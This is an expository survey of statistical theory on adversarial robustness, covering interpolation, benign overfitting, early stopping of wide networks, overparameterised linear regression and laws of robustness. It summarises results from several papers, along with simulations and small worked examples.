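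A minimax rate describes the hardest functions in a class, so a particular f may be much easier to estimate robustly. If f is constant, for example, its variation adds nothing to the error, and a nearly flat estimator can have a robust excess risk far below r².

The number of inputs must also stay fixed as the sample grows. With β = 1 and 100 inputs, halving the clean term would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as much data. Even with a million observations, the critical radius would be 0.87, in a cube with sides of length 1. These rates therefore cannot explain why image networks with thousands of inputs are accurate on clean images but fail under tiny perturbations. Hou and colleagues describe the case where the number of inputs grows with the sample as an open problem.

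## Models that fit the training data exactly

Large neural networks often fit every training outcome almost exactly, including the noise, and still predict new cases well. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. An interpolating estimator, which fits every training outcome exactly, can reach the best possible clean rate and still fail under perturbations that would hardly affect other estimators.

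### A spike at every training point

Chhor and colleagues proved in 2024 that interpolation does not worsen the minimax rate for clean inputs. One estimator that achieves this rate is a local average in which a training point's weight grows without limit as the input approaches it. At a training input, that point's outcome outweighs all the others, so the prediction equals it. A short distance away, the estimator averages over many neighbours, as an ordinary local average does.

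The fitted function therefore follows f closely except for a narrow spike at each training point, about as high as the noise in that point's outcome. As in the earlier examples, these spikes hardly affect the clean risk, but an adversary can reach one from any input within r of a training point.

Peng and Yang calculated how much this costs. They consider estimators whose prediction at every training input is within δ of the recorded outcome, so δ = 0 means an exact fit. For normally distributed noise and a Hölder class of functions, the smallest robust excess risk that any such estimator can guarantee is of order

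r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + ∫ E max over Xᵢ in A(x) of (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² dx.

The first two terms are the minimax rate without interpolation. The third term is an average over all inputs x. For each x, it subtracts δ from the absolute value of the noise at every training point within the adversary's reach, squares the results, and takes the largest. The subscript + means that negative differences are replaced by zero before squaring. The maximum is zero if no training point is within reach.

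To derive the third term, suppose that f = 0. Every training outcome is then pure noise, and the prediction at Xᵢ must be at least |ξᵢ| − δ in absolute value. An adversary who starts at x can present any training input in A(x), and will choose the one with the largest |ξᵢ|.

Every interpolating estimator has at least this much added risk, and some have no more. Peng and Yang start with an estimator that has the optimal robust rate and change its predictions only at the training inputs, just enough to bring each prediction within δ of the corresponding outcome. The estimator can also be continuous, or even smooth, if the changes stay within small enough neighbourhoods of those inputs.

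### Exact and approximate fits

For an exact fit, the size of the third term depends on nrᵈ, which is roughly the number of training points within reach:

| Training points within reach | Order of the third term |
|---|---|
| Far fewer than one | nrᵈ |
| About one | Constant, so the risk does not converge to zero |
| More than a multiple of log n | log(nrᵈ), so the risk grows without limit |

With n = 1,000, β = 1, one input and all constants set to 1, the critical radius is 0.00001 with interpolation and 0.1 without it.

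The same orders apply if δ is at most a constant times σ. Interpolation stops being harmful when δ is at least a constant times √(log n), but that threshold is about the size of the largest noise value in the sample, so the estimator no longer has to fit much noise. If δ grows more slowly than √(log n), such as like the cube root of log n, and at least about one training point is within reach, the third term shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

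Peng and Yang apply their bound to neural networks whose squared training errors sum to at most a constant times σ². This condition is strict, and much of the damage occurs without it. Suppose f = 0 and the average squared training error is σ²/100. Then at most 4% of the predictions at training inputs can differ from the outcome by more than σ/2. About 32% of normal noise values exceed σ in size, so at least about 28% of these predictions must be wrong by σ/2 or more. An adversary who can reach many training points can therefore usually find an error of at least σ/2.

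### Why more data can reduce robustness

The third term grows with the sample because the largest of many noise values tends to be larger than the largest of a few. A normal noise value exceeds tσ in size with probability at most e^(−t²/2). Among k values, the expected number above tσ is therefore at most k·e^(−t²/2), which falls to 1 at t = √(2 log k). The largest value is about this size when k is large, so its square is about 2σ² log k. The exact medians are somewhat lower:

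| Noise values, k | Median size of the largest | Its square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83σ | 3.4σ² |
| 100 | 2.70σ | 7.3σ² |
| 1,000 | 3.39σ | 11.5σ² |

Suppose f = 0, the single input is uniform between 0 and 1, and r = 0.05. Away from the ends, the adversary can reach about a tenth of the training points. With 100 observations, that is about 10 points, so the worst squared error of an exact fit is typically at least 3.4σ². With 10,000 observations, it is typically at least 11.5σ², even though a well-designed interpolating estimator has lower clean excess risk than it did with 100. Peng and Yang call this increase in error the "curse of sample size". Functions in a Hölder class are bounded, so with enough data an exact fit has a higher worst-case robust risk than always predicting zero.

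The radius at which the risk stops converging grows with the number of inputs, because additional inputs spread the training points out. This radius is of order n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training points and d is the number of inputs. For n = 1,000, n^(−1/d) is 0.001 with one input, about 0.03 with two and about 0.5 with ten.

### Simulations and the fuel-economy data

Peng and Yang compared six methods on simulated data with a single input, uniform between −2 and 2, and normal noise with variance 0.5. The table gives their results for the true function x³ − x and 80 training points, as median squared errors against that function over 100 repetitions.

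| Method | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved to within 0.91 of every outcome | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, moved to within 0.3 of every outcome | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with unbounded weights, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Neural network with the smallest weights, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

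The first three methods differ only at the 80 training inputs, so their clean errors are identical. The fourth is almost as accurate on clean inputs, but the attack multiplies its error by nine, even though it can reach only about two training points from a typical input. The network's errors varied widely between repetitions.

The curse of sample size also appeared for the function x + cos(3x) with r = 0.1. When the sample grew from 80 to 300, the local polynomial's error under attack fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the error of the version with unbounded weights rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

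On the Auto MPG data, Peng and Yang kept training the network that used weight and horsepower past the 30 passes that gave the lowest clean error. By 1,000 passes, its median clean error had risen by 14%, to 0.681. Its error at an attack radius of 0.1 had risen from 1.313 to 3.042, although the 3.042 has a standard error of 1.213. The error under attack was lowest after 20 passes, so training until clean error is lowest is already too long for robustness.

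With all seven predictors, both errors were lower and the attack made less difference. If the inputs were uniformly distributed, an adversary with a radius of 0.1 could reach about 12 of the 300 training cars with two predictors and about 0.004 with seven. The real figure for seven is surely higher, because heavy cars also tend to have powerful engines, but the direction of the change agrees with the theory.

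### Wide neural networks

The lower bound applies to every model that fits the data exactly, but it does not show when a network becomes fragile during training. Hou and colleagues study this for very wide networks. Training changes each weight of such a network so little that its predictions depend almost linearly on the weights. The network then behaves like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a weight change that raises the prediction at one input also raises it at another.

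Gradient descent fits broad patterns in the data first, then fine ones, including most of the noise. Stopping after a time t therefore resembles ridge regression with a penalty of about 1/t. Hou and colleagues reach the optimal robust rate without adversarial training by stopping at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), where s is the number of derivatives of f.

If a model fits the training data exactly, and the number of training points within the adversary's reach grows without limit, the robust excess risk is at least a constant times log(nrᵈ). The proof uses the largest and smallest noise values within reach. Apart from the variation in f, the predictions must span the range between these values, so the worst squared error is at least the square of half that range.

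The same bound already holds at any training time above n^(1+6/d), which is very late when there are few input variables. With n = 1,000, one input variable and s = 1, the best stopping time is of order 100, but the theorem applies only after a time of 10²¹. This threshold is so late because the last pattern to be fitted depends on the two closest training inputs, which can be extremely close together. The theory does not show how quickly robustness declines between these times.

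An exact fit with the ordinary NTK can also have poor clean risk. Haas and colleagues remedied this in 2023 by adding a very narrow spike to the kernel. Their estimator fits every outcome exactly, yet its clean excess risk converges to zero for smooth f. Hou and colleagues prove that its robust excess risk, which measures error under attack, still grows at least like log(nrᵈ).

They calculated the training path of an infinitely wide network on three data sets: a sine curve with one input and noise of standard deviation 0.3, a sine function of the average of five inputs with the same noise, and diabetes patient records with ten inputs. They used attack radii of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. In every case the error fell and then rose as training continued. It rose sharply on the sine curve and levelled off at a high value on the other two data sets. Because the error also rose at radius 0, these experiments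 support early stopping but do not show a case where overfitting is harmless without an attack. A separate network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten noisy points, developed sharp peaks at those points.

Hou and colleagues also tried to repair overfitted networks by smoothing. For each input, they computed predictions at many randomly perturbed copies, discarded the most extreme predictions and averaged the rest. This kept the error stable on the one-input sine curve, even after about a million training steps, but worked poorly on the five-input data and the diabetes data.

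### Linear models with more coefficients than observations

A linear function can fit noise by using many inputs that vary little, even though it cannot have isolated spikes. Suppose the outcome depends on one input with variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1. There are also a million irrelevant inputs, each with variance one millionth. With 1,000 observations and σ = 1, the interpolating function with the smallest coefficients uses the irrelevant inputs to fit the noise. The squared coefficients on those inputs add up to about 1,000.

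On a new input, these coefficients add only about 0.001 to the clean excess risk, because the irrelevant inputs vary so little and their effects mostly cancel. The total clean excess risk is about 0.002. An adversary with a Euclidean radius of 0.1 can align all the irrelevant inputs with their coefficients, which raises the robust excess risk to about 10, compared with 0.01 for the true function.

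Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that this happens generally. Under the standard conditions for benign overfitting in linear regression, and unless the noise is very small, the clean excess risk of this interpolating function converges to zero while its robust excess risk at any fixed radius grows without limit.

In the example, ridge regression with a penalty of 0.03 solves the problem, reducing the robust excess risk to about 0.03 and leaving the clean excess risk at about 0.002. Hao and Zhang describe other cases where this doesn't work. If the inputs' variances and true coefficients both decline slowly enough, every penalty either lets the robust risk grow without limit or makes the clean risk converge more slowly than it would without a penalty. They extend their first result to two-layer networks in the NTK setting,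 but Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

Hao and Zhang find no such explosion without noise, because the interpolating function's coefficient vector is then never longer than the true one. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that a ridge penalty can still improve robustness in this case. The paper assumes that the inputs are independent with equal variance, and that the adversary can move an input only in directions that leave the true outcome unchanged.

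They split the estimated coefficients into a part parallel to the true coefficients and a part at right angles to them. Only the second part is open to attack, and a ridge penalty shrinks it faster than it adds error to the first. With four times as many coefficients as observations, true coefficients of length 1 and r = 0.4, their formula gives:

| Estimator | Clean excess risk | Robust excess risk |
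|---|---|---|
| Interpolating function | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 3 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Always zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two papers are compatible. Interpolation without noise reduces robustness by a few per cent here, but by a factor of several hundred in the example with noise.

Fitting noisy labels can be less harmful in classification, where the score only needs the right sign to fit a label. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still have nearly optimal clean and adversarial risks if the perturbations are moderate.

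### Can larger models interpolate smoothly?

In an influential paper, *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) argue that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit change in the input. If a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions with a training error clearly below the noise variance σ², then L must be at least of order √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors.

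The bound follows from counting functions. Isoperimetry, the condition on the inputs, means that any function with a small L is nearly constant over most inputs, as on a high-dimensional sphere. A single such function therefore fits n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of moderate size can represent roughly eᵖ distinct functions, again ignoring logarithms, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

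Fitting n training points in d dimensions with a smooth function requires about nd parameters, d times as many as a fit that need not be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a smooth fit to the MNIST digits requires one to ten million parameters, based on a guess at the data's effective number of dimensions. In experiments from 2018, networks became robust at between 0.2 and 3 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative.

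They also show that nd parameters can be enough. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly at least 1 apart, unless there are enormously many of them. Each training point can therefore have its own wide, gentle bump, as high as the outcome there, without any overlap. The sum of the bumps fits every outcome exactly and has a moderate slope, but it is useless on its own because it predicts zero at almost every new input. Adding bumps to an accurate smooth estimator, each as high as the estimator's error at that training point, would give a fit that is exact, accurate and smooth.

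Peng and Yang prove that no network design makes an exact fit robust, but they hold the number of input variables fixed while the sample grows, so training points eventually crowd together. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove that any function that fits bounded data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant L of at least order n^(1/d), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of input variables, however many parameters the function has. With a million observations, n^(1/d) is 1,000 for two input variables, 4 for ten and 1.01 for a thousand. Extra parameters therefore cannot prevent steep slopes when there are few input variables, but the bound barely constrains the slope when there are many.

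Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving the conjecture that larger models with benign overfitting are more robust, but it does not contradict Bubeck and Sellke's law. A linear function has only d parameters, so √(nd/p) is √n no matter how many inputs one adds. In the example with a million irrelevant inputs, L is about 32, which is √1,000. The law also gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit. A model with nd parameters can fit the data smoothly, but training may still produce a steep function.

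Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness assumes weights of moderate size, and they showed that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations and weights of any size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to more kinds of data, including observations that depend on earlier ones.

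Bubeck and Sellke left open how L relates to the error on new inputs under attack. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for squared loss. If a function fits the training data exactly, its average worst-case error on those data is at most L²r², while its worst-case error on new data is at least σ². The gap is at least σ² − L²r², so a very smooth interpolating function looks far more robust on its training data than it is on new data. However, every function has an expected error of at least σ² on new data, so the gap does not show that interpolation made the function fragile.

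Theories that attribute adversarial risk to closely packed training points require impossibly large samples for image classifiers. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove that any classifier that fits randomly mislabelled data has an adversarial risk of at least one quarter once the sample is large enough. They estimate that this would take about 10⁷⁸⁴ images for MNIST if each pixel can change by 0.2. Yet in earlier experiments, fitting wrong labels made networks much more vulnerable to adversarial changes with only 50,000 training images.

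A better proof cannot close this gap without further assumptions. On a high-dimensional sphere, Paleka and Sanyal construct classifiers that fit 1.01ᵈ noisy labels and remain robust. Many functions fit the data, and they conclude that an explanation has to consider which ones a network's training tends to select.
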